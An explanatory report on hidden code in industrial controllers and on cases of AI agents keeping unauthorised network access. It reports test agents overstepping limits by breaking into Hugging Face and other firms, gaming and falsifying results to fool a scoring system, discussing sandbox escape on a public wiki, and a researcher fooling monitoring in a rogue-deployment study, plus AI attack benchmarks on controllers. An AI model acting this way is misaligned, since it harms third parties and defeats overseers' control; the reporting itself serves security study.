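Some of that code may still be there. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and other agencies (AA26-097A), says that the malicious code "continues to be observed to date". This could mean that some owners never cleaned their controllers, or that the same code keeps turning up on new ones. If some owners never cleaned theirs, the code has stayed in those controllers for more than two and a half years after the hackers announced it on the screen.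 Persistence would then depend less on concealment than on whether anyone maintains the device.

The advisory itself, which the agencies published in April 2026 and updated in July, is about a newer campaign. Since at least March 2026, Iranian-linked hackers have disrupted controllers at American water utilities, energy companies and local governments. The April version named Rockwell Automation's controllers, and the update added controllers from Schneider Electric and Siemens. The hackers connected from rented servers using the manufacturers' own programming software, copied the controllers' programs and altered or deleted parts of them. Some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations.

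Some of these changes were hard to notice. The FBI says some disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without operators being warned. At one site, the hackers kept the logic that ran the process and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. The agencies also trace some of the hackers' internet addresses back to January 2025, more than a year before the first disruptions they describe. The hackers may have been exploring American controllers throughout that time, but linking an address to the group does not show when any particular break-in happened.

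A cyberattack on Minnesota water systems in July 2026 caused visible disruption within hours. Hackers hit more than 30 systems between the nights of 26 and 27 July, according to SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026), and by Monday morning city officials were finding outages. McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026) reports that a water operator in the small town of Braham found that the treatment plant's pump was not working. US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

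Utilities in at least seven states reported similar incidents that week. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says the hackers changed the controllers' addresses and passwords, which locked the utilities out. Some systems lost water pressure and others flooded. At least one organisation also found altered programs after its staff noticed that the logic differed between sites.

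The attacks seem to be getting less conspicuous. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the group's move from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls, at sites in the US and the UK.

| Case | What the attackers changed in field devices | How long it lasted there | What exposed the attack |
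|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Controller programs | Not published | A faulty Windows computer |
| Triton | Safety controllers' firmware, in memory only | Unknown, lost on a full reset | Refinery shutdown |
| Industroyer | No lasting change known | Not applicable | Blackout |
| Industroyer2 | No lasting change known | Not applicable | Defenders found it before the planned blackout |
| Pipedream | No known use | Not applicable | Not published |
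| FrostyGoop | Older firmware installed | Not published | Loss of heating |
| IOCONTROL | Backdoor on Linux devices | Not published | Claroty obtained a copy |
| Unitronics, 2023 | Controller programs | Possibly over two and a half years | The hackers' own message |
| AA26-097A, 2026 | Controller programs | Not published | Disruption, at some sites |

### Why there are so few cases

The main obstacle is the amount of work an attacker has to do for each type of device. Triton worked on only one processor model, running firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4. CISA says newer models in the same product line use a different type of processor and would have needed a different version of the malware. Engineers also configure each safety system for its own plant, even when the hardware is identical, and Dragos judged that this made the attack "extremely difficult" to spread to other sites. More than 15,000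 sites use these controllers, according to Cisco, and only one is known to have been a victim.

This obstacle may be shrinking. Pipedream and IOCONTROL both show that attackers can reuse their work when devices share software. Researchers have also begun to test how much AI can help, including on a controller made by the German company WAGO.

A PLC's small memory is another constraint. Hackers can fit some extra logic into it, but that logic follows fixed rules and cannot adapt when the plant changes. In the Stuxnet and Triton attacks, the more complicated software ran on a Windows computer. A rogue agent could likewise leave an altered program or a small backdoor in a controller, but the agent itself would have to run somewhere else.

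Mistakes in a controller are also unusually visible, because a hacker who crashes one may stop a turbine or a refinery and prompt engineers to investigate. When government analysts tested Triton, repeated attempts to load its code caused at least one of the controller's processors to fail. An AI agent that learned about a plant by trial and error would risk causing a similar failure with each attempt.

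Ordinary maintenance can also remove malicious code, because engineers usually keep a copy of each controller's program and reload it when something goes wrong. Staff at the smaller Polish plant restored their controllers this way without knowing there had been an attack. Signed firmware and physical key switches, where owners use them, block many unauthorised changes.

Most attackers have had no need to stay in a controller. Industroyer could open breakers from a Windows computer, and the hackers in Minnesota could reach the controllers over the internet at any time. This may explain some of the gap in the record. If owners disconnect their controllers from the internet and monitor their Windows computers more closely, attackers will have more reason to hide code in the controllers themselves.

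### Few operators check

These arguments all suggest that hidden code in controllers is rare. The lack of published cases is much weaker evidence of this than it seems, because few operators check what their controllers are running. The SANS survey showed that monitoring is weakest at the levels where controllers sit.

Most known cases were discovered because a Windows computer malfunctioned, a refinery stopped, homes lost heating or the hackers announced themselves. At Petro Rabigh, engineers investigated a controller that had been tampered with, found nothing suspicious and put it back into service. The best example of people noticing a change in the logic itself is the organisation that found altered programs in July 2026. Its staff could do so because they had several sites to compare, which a small utility with one treatment plant does not.

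Reloading a saved program may not remove malicious code either. If the backup was made after the hackers changed the program, it will match the running copy, and restoring it will put their changes back. AA26-097A advises owners to compare each running program with a copy they know to be good, and to make sure that their backups don't contain the malicious logic. This advice was added only in July 2026, along with guidance on finding changes in reusable blocks of code, which the same engineers may have copied into many programs.

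So hostile code is probably less common in controllers than on the Windows computers around them, since the technical obstacles exist whether or not anyone looks for it. We won't know how much less common until many more owners routinely compare the code running on their controllers with the code their engineers wrote.

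## Have AI agents ever kept unauthorised access to a network?

AI agents have twice kept unauthorised access to a company's network for more than a week. Both times the company was OpenAI, which had built the agents and was running them in a hacking test. OpenAI had asked them to attack practice targets, but nobody told them to break into a real company's network. By contrast, people directed the intrusions into utilities and wrote the code that altered controllers. The two OpenAI cases are the closest known examples of a rogue agent keeping access to a network, although OpenAI unintentionally helped the agents a great deal.

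### From a test to an intrusion

Two detailed accounts describe what happened. One is a technical report from OpenAI, which includes a timeline. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company.

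The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to keep working at hard problems and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

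The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By late May some agents had also reached the internet without permission, and an internal team at OpenAI had noticed both kinds of behaviour.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator-level access to the package server and created accounts for themselves. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised account, took the server offline and revoked the agents'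 credentials.

OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. That evening one of them started a new message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used.

Roughly 700 of those agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to control over machines in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

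Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the US think tank IST. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming the company whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It learned of its agents' role after a separate alert on 19 July about suspicious activity on its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had taken some of them.

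### Nine days, twelve days and two days

The agents had administrator-level access to the package server for about nine days, from 26 June to 5 July. They had unauthorised access to the internet, and at times to much of the surrounding network, for about twelve days, from 8 July until OpenAI shut them out on 19 and 20 July. They were inside Hugging Face for about two days.

The first period ended after the agents gave themselves away by crashing the server, much as the hackers in Poland and Ukraine revealed themselves by attacking. OpenAI's routine monitoring led to the end of the second. No published account of a long stay in a utility describes one ending that way. At Hugging Face, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process at OpenAI probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked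 out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of these took the lockout for a technical fault and decided to wait.

No single agent ran for the whole of either period of access at OpenAI. Each had a limited budget, and even the long-running ones worked for days, not weeks. The access continued after they stopped because they left notes and other material for later agents. The agent that started the July message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then organised the work of hundreds of others. After 13 July another group of agents found the board and adopted its customs. On 19 July agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

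Unlike human hackers, these agents could not come back on their own after stopping, but OpenAI kept launching new ones in the same environment, so there was always a running model to find the old access. Nobody would keep launching new agents for an intruder in a substation, but a company that regularly runs its own AI agents inside its network might accidentally let access persist this way if one agent left behind something the next could find.

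The rebuild of 6 July erased the old message board, and OpenAI had closed the route by which the agents became administrators, but they had a new board running within three days. OpenAI explains that the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvised communication. The model itself had probably learned the habit, so cleaning a server could not remove it.

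### How much their developer helped them

The agents met most of the five conditions for persistence at OpenAI because they were already inside its network. The conditions were harder to meet at Hugging Face, where the agents had to get in from outside.

| Condition | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Get in | Started inside, with a shared login to the package server | Broke in from outside |
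| Have somewhere to run | OpenAI supplied the computers | Kept running at OpenAI |
| Reach the model | OpenAI ran the model | Relied on unauthorised internet access from OpenAI |
| Survive restarts and repairs | Lost access on 5 July, found a new way out by 8 July | No known return after 13 July |
| Go unnoticed | Alert within a day, but staff let the run continue | Hugging Face noticed within days |

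The Hugging Face column is better evidence about what might happen in an industrial network. It shows that an agent can operate in someone else's network without moving its model there. But OpenAI was still paying for the computers and electricity. An agent that had left the laboratory would have to find its own computing power, and this incident did not test whether it could.

The agents were bad at avoiding detection, even though OpenAI's staff made it easy for them. The alert of 27 June came less than a day after they gained administrator access. The monitoring worked, but the response failed, partly because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. OpenAI says the incident responders did not recognise the message board's significance at the time. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant made a similar mistake when they saw odd activity and assumed their contractors had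 innocently caused it.

OpenAI now has a system that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misconduct. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A utility could not monitor an intruding agent this way, because the agent's reasoning would be on somebody else's computer.

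### Were the agents trying to survive?

The agents seem to have mainly been trying to pass a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved at OpenAI, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues reached the slightly different conclusion that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scoring worked so that they could disguise their cheating. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks without solving them, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had got those answers. The investigators understand that OpenAI had no such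 check. If so, the agents could have cheated without the intrusion by submitting the answers they already had.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in shared computers or credentials, the closest thing in the sample to a desire for power. These numbers are rough because an AI model did the sorting and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

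Commentators disagree about what to call the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which includes the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. The security company Recorded Future, in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, mainly blames the people running the models. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, said in Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the incident should make people take loss of control seriously. He pointed out that nobody was directing the agents, nobody had intended the attack and it did real harm.

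Some of this dispute is about the word "rogue". Whether an agent counts as rogue depends on whose wishes it defies and whether anyone is directing it, not on what it wants. OpenAI's poor containment doesn't change what the agents did. Many of them recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

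There is good evidence against the idea that these agents wanted to survive. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agent approved such an experiment on condition that the volunteer accept "permadeath". Wijk and colleagues also found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by humans. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain records that agents had falsified in small trials, but they did this mainly to fool the scoring system. The researchers caution that their search could have missed clearer examples, and that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts.

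The agents kept their access because it was useful for the task, which counts against the claim that today's agents seek survival. But the incident also shows that agents can persist without seeking survival, and an unauthorised administrator account is a problem for the network's owner regardless of why it was created.

Motive probably affects where agents go and how long they stay. An agent trying to pass a test has no reason to enter a power company's network unless it expects to find something useful there, and no reason to remain once the test is over. An agent with an open-ended job might find extra access useful for as long as the job lasted. No public case shows an agent keeping access for this reason.

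OpenAI found that its agents probed their surroundings more and more as one training run went on, because doing so sometimes earned them a reward. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it also found that the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut the rate of attacks on outside infrastructure by more than 99 percent.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

A few months earlier, METR had considered whether agents could do something like this. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment without anyone's knowledge, but could not make it very robust.

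METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) says the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. They were good at engineering work whose results are easy to check, but considerably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps outside an artificial scenario to gain long-term power, although agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits.

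A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as what 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls an "evil Claude", and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. The researcher had an advantage over a real model, though, because Anthropic's monitors can read much of a model's reasoning but did not cover the researcher's private notes. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had.

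The events of July fit METR's assessment fairly well. The agents had little trouble getting started, but they did not last once OpenAI made stopping them a priority. Responders began halting the test less than six hours after the alert on 19 July, and during the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But OpenAI had started these agents and knew they were running, so the incident is weak evidence about whether agents could keep running a model that nobody knew about.

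The OpenAI case suggests that a large developer can lose track of its own models. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using the research model and closely related models was shut down. On 29 July, they found another version still in light use. OpenAI does not suggest that agents had hidden it.

METR's conclusions have limits too. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without explanation and remove confidential details from the published report. The conclusions are also about models from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

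### Anthropic's three intrusions

AI agents have also entered other companies' networks without permission, and some of those companies did not notice. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during six of those runs.

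Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so the models reached real systems without escaping from anything. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company the model had not known about. A third model broke into an internet-facing application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

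At least one of these intrusions happened in April, and nobody discovered it until late July, a dwell time of about three months. But Anthropic describes no attempt by a model to keep its access after a run had ended, so the intrusions themselves were probably brief. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything themselves. For a plant operator, this may be more worrying than the Hugging Face intrusion, because the models used only basic methods and ordinary companies still failed to notice.

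Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) takes a similar view of both companies' incidents. This view seems right for the model that stopped, but generous to Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on.

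### The German wiki

In the longest-running case, four researchers reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had been using DseWiki, a German programming site that volunteers edit, as a message board. The agents had not broken into the site. The activity began in May and continued through June, and nobody noticed until late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The agents also left backup pages intended to survive a clean-up.

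The Next Web reports more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers report 18,000 posts. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 names that agents gave themselves over six weeks. OpenAI had asked the agents to look things up on the web and had meant them to read pages but not edit them. The agents exchanged answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers' view that the agents did this "primarily to help them succeed at their task". This matches the findings about Hugging Face, but here the researchers could not read the agents' reasoning.

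The posts stopped abruptly, and the researchers wondered whether OpenAI had found out. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had kept quiet about the matter for weeks. Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that volunteers have since traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and many are unconfirmed.

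Writing on a public wiki is much easier than staying inside a private network, so the two months are little evidence of agents' ability to evade a defender. They show that agents can leave thousands of publicly visible traces for months if nobody is looking. Many small utilities have nobody watching their control equipment.

### No known case has reached industrial equipment

No public case shows an AI agent acting on its own inside an operational technology (OT) network. *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), by OT-ISAC, an information-sharing group for industrial operators, reported no sign that the agents had reached control systems, engineering workstations or remote support for plants. It rated the immediate threat to OT operations as low. The advisory came out on 24 July, before OpenAI's full account, which also mentions no industrial systems. Anthropic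 has not named the three organisations its models entered, but it describes ordinary IT there, such as databases and web applications. Hackers have used AI against a Mexican water utility, but people directed that attack.

Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER's *Minutes to exploit, months to recover* that infrastructure operators should nevertheless treat the incidents as near misses. The agents broke into fairly sophisticated companies as a side effect of pursuing something else. He says AI can now find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while operators take months to discover and recover from an intrusion. His employer sells security services to these operators, so he has an interest in their being concerned.

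"Near miss" is too strong a term for the Hugging Face intrusion, because nothing suggests that the agents were heading towards a utility. It fits Anthropic's malicious package better, because any organisation that installed the package during that hour, including a power station operator, could have become a victim.

*Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026), from the technology news site Machine, argues that people with simple tools are still the greater danger. Just before the wiki story broke, saboteurs in Brandenburg fired conductive material at high-voltage lines, causing two short circuits and temporarily stopping a generating unit. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne knocked out five units totalling 4,200 megawatts of capacity, though the wider electricity supply remained stable. No AI agent is known to have done anything comparable.

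On present evidence, Machine is right about physical damage. That doesn't settle how much operators should worry about an agent that stays in a network, because the two threats require different defences. The saboteurs in Germany didn't need lasting access, and the attack near Cologne was obvious as soon as the generating units went offline. If an agent kept access to a control network without damaging anything, the network's operators would have no outage to alert them.

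## How well do AI agents handle industrial systems?

Nobody has found a rogue agent in industrial equipment, but several teams have set AI models to work on it in laboratories. In these tests, the best models could reach control equipment within minutes and disturb a physical process within an hour when nobody defended the network. They were much worse at putting their own code into a controller. None of the published tests ran long enough to show whether an agent could stay in an industrial network for months.

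Several of these tests come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they simulate. The results may be right, but these companies have little reason to publish a test in which the AI did badly.

### Reaching the control network

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios in the isolated OT laboratory of Booz Allen, an American consultancy and defence contractor. The models navigated industrial systems they had not seen before, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromise at the edge of the network to the control network inside it.

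News reports differ on what the 16 minutes cover. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) includes the manipulation of equipment in that time. Townsend's more specific account gives 16 minutes as the time it took to reach the control network. Timing also seems to have started after the outer edge was breached, so the figure probably excludes the first break-in.

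If the models met every objective, the test cannot show which obstacles would have stopped them. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. The company says in *OT Cybersecurity for Business* that it has carried out more than 500 OT security assessments and runs three OT laboratories. In September 2026 it launched a product meant to mislead AI attackers, according to the trade site ExecutiveBiz.

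The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that takes seven steps to complete. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers models released up to February 2026. The most recent of them averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

That changed within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still could not finish Cooling Tower, and neither could the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tried. Then a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

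According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos, both failed on the ordinary IT steps that come before the control system. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of how well they would have handled the industrial part. They also suggest that a model that improves at ordinary hacking will get further into industrial networks, even if it learns nothing new about industrial systems.

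AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The simulated networks were small, the agents already had access to them, and nobody was defending or monitoring them. Agents were not penalized for setting off alarms, however many they triggered. AISI says its results do not show how these abilities would carry over to real, defended systems.

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to help defenders rehearse by re-creating attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had built much of the agent's toolkit in advance, although Claude found a substitute when one of the tools failed. Anthropic makes Claude,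 so it had an interest in showing that the model was useful to defenders.

### Disturbing a physical process

Reaching a controller is only part of an attack on a plant. Changing a value in the controller often has no effect, because the value doesn't affect the process or because the control program soon overwrites it. An intruder who wants to overfill a tank, for example, has to work against the program that controls its level.

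*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of this part of the problem. The researchers are academics in China and Britain, and the main thing they have to promote is the test itself. They connected four real controllers, from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each to computer simulations of four processes, such as heating a liquid or keeping a tank filled to the right level. An agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It then had an hour and 100 actions to work out how to communicate with the controller and push the process into the harmful state.

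Five models tried every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. They reached the goal in 75 runs, or 31 percent. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 accounted for more than half of the successes.

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 |
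| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 |

The researchers used evidence from the network and the simulated process, instead of the agents' accounts, to record how far each run got. In 98 runs, the agent never got a valid reading from the controller. Almost all of these failures involved two of the four controllers. GPT 5.5 got readings from those two in 16 of 24 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 24, while the other three models failed every time.

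The variety of equipment stopped most of the models but only slowed GPT 5.5, even though it had no instructions for the particular controller it was given. GPT 5.5's result is some evidence against the argument that attackers have to start over for each type of controller. However, the agents were only reading and changing values, while Triton's developers had to write code that would run inside a controller, which is a different and harder task.

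Another 62 runs failed later, after the agents had changed a value that mattered to the process but could not hold the process in the harmful state. The hardest of the four processes had linked tanks, and the agent had to raise one while keeping another within a narrow range. Only 11 of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value in that process succeeded. GPT 5.5 again did far better than the other models. Across all four processes, it reached the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it had changed a relevant value.

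Even GPT 5.5 was not very consistent, succeeding in all three attempts with only 9 of the 16 combinations. In a real plant, an agent that succeeds two times out of three would cause an unexplained disturbance the third time.

The paper tests whether agents can turn access to a controller into what its subtitle calls "sustained physical impact". Readers interested in persistence might misread "sustained", which here means that the harmful condition lasted 30 seconds. The average run took about half an hour. The rules banned control loops that keep running on their own and kept the agents away from the functions that manage the controller itself. The researchers reset the controller between runs. These were sensible choices for a fair and safe test, but they ruled out any attempt to persist.

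Whether a real attack does harm also seems to depend on how well the attacker understands the process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. In the handful that reached machinery, the result depended on whether the attacker knew enough about it to break it. An intruder at an Israeli food producer knew enough to destroy the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

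GPT 5.5's results suggest that AI can supply some of this understanding. But the simulated processes were simple, and the researchers had described them to the agent. A real refrigeration plant has many more parts, and an intruder may have to work out what they do from incomplete drawings or the readings alone.

### Putting code into a controller

The security company Forescout tried a harder task and got a much less impressive result. It already had a working attack on one controller made by the German company WAGO. Its researchers asked Claude to adapt the attack to a similar WAGO controller, and gave it the firmware and a real device to practise on.

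Claude needed a lot of help. It pursued wrong theories, studied unrelated code and in several sessions ran out of room for the text it was working with. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6, steered it away from dead ends and pointed it to the part of the firmware that mattered. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in usage fees. Once Claude could run code on the controller, it produced two small demonstration programs in 12 minutes.

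The researchers then asked for an implant, meaning code on the controller that would accept commands from outside. While testing one version, Claude permanently disabled the controller.

That was the only attempt in any of these tests to leave a working foothold in a controller, and it broke the device. In a plant, that failure would be very hard to miss, and an engineer would come to replace the controller. One broken device is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, but human hackers have had similar failures. The hackers behind Triton crashed a refinery's safety controllers twice while developing it.

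Forescout is unusually frank for a company that sells OT security. It accepts that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the original attack sooner and more cheaply without AI, and still had a working controller at the end. It expects the need for expert help to shrink as models improve. It also thinks an agent with permission to work on a physical system making a mistake is a more immediate danger than an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller.

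Press coverage made the result sound stronger than it was. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, linked it to the attacks on American water utilities. The connection is loose because those hackers found controllers exposed to the internet and did not need an exploit of this kind.

### Planning without equipment

Frenos, another cybersecurity company, tested whether ten models could plan an attack, without letting them carry it out. It gave them information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps to a particular objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

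Three other models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did better than all three, at 36.2 percent. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name any of the ten models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker frontier models lacked the ability or declined the task.

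A plan also avoids the problems that stopped many agents in Zhou and colleagues' test, where the controller did not respond or the process drifted back to normal. So the 90 percent figure is best read as evidence that some models know how industrial attacks work. It might understate what the models can do at this task, since Frenos guided them with a fairly simple program and thinks a better one would have helped.

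Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas told Axios that AI could quietly map an industrial network without the time pressure human hackers face. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin added that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. These claims matter most for persistence, but the Frenos study tested neither. Time pressure has not been much of a handicap for human hackers anyway, since Volt Typhoon stayed in some office networks for five years.

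### Newer models than the ones tested

Every model named in these studies is already out of date. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT 5.5, AISI's best result came from Claude Mythos Preview, and Forescout used a Claude model from February 2026. By late October, Booz Allen was testing Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for its Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of models by hacking ability. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had replaced those two models as well.

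The index tests 30 models on an ordinary IT network with no industrial equipment. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, taking full administrative control of the network in every attempt. Since earlier models failed AISI's industrial scenario at the IT stage, a model this strong at IT would probably get further. The published industrial tests are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often a current model would fail. Forescout's result may be the most outdated, because it depended so heavily on a researcher's help.

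Booz Allen found that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks for a customer without special access. Refusals do little to limit models that people can run on their own computers, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, the strongest Chinese model in the index. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks, compared with 86 for the best American model and 47 for the previous best Chinese model. Refusals are also a weak guide to what a rogue agent would do, since it is already acting against its developer's wishes.

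### AI in real attacks on utilities

The best-documented real attack took place in Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one or more unidentified hackers broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. In January the hackers entered the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Investigators know the details because the company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the hackers' material in late February. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 items from it, mostly malicious programs that AI had written.

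The hackers asked Claude to explore the office network. Within hours, it found a server that passes data between the utility's industrial systems and its offices. Nobody had told it to look for industrial systems, but it identified the server as an important target and a possible way into them. Claude researched the product and made many automated login attempts, which all failed. Dragos found no sign that the hackers entered the industrial network.

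Claude did much of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program that it kept improving during the intrusion. Dragos saw no new methods and no special industrial skill, but the AI added speed and a focus on industrial equipment that the hackers themselves had not shown. Dragos sells OT monitoring and recommends it in the same article, but it also says that it has not seen autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems in its investigations, which suggests that it was not only trying to frighten customers.

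The Monterrey case is relevant to rogue agents mainly because Claude noticed the industrial server without being asked. An agent exploring a utility's office network for an unrelated reason might notice one too. But people had started this intrusion and chosen the victim, and Claude was already looking for valuable targets on their behalf. It is much less clear that an agent with a different task would take any interest in such a server.

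In August 2026, five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A, 2026) describes hackers who look for poorly protected controllers on the internet and use AI to write programs that can read and change what is on them. The hackers disguise these programs as legitimate monitoring tools. The most frequent targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, stressed in a press release (2026) that hackers are also targeting other manufacturers' controllers.

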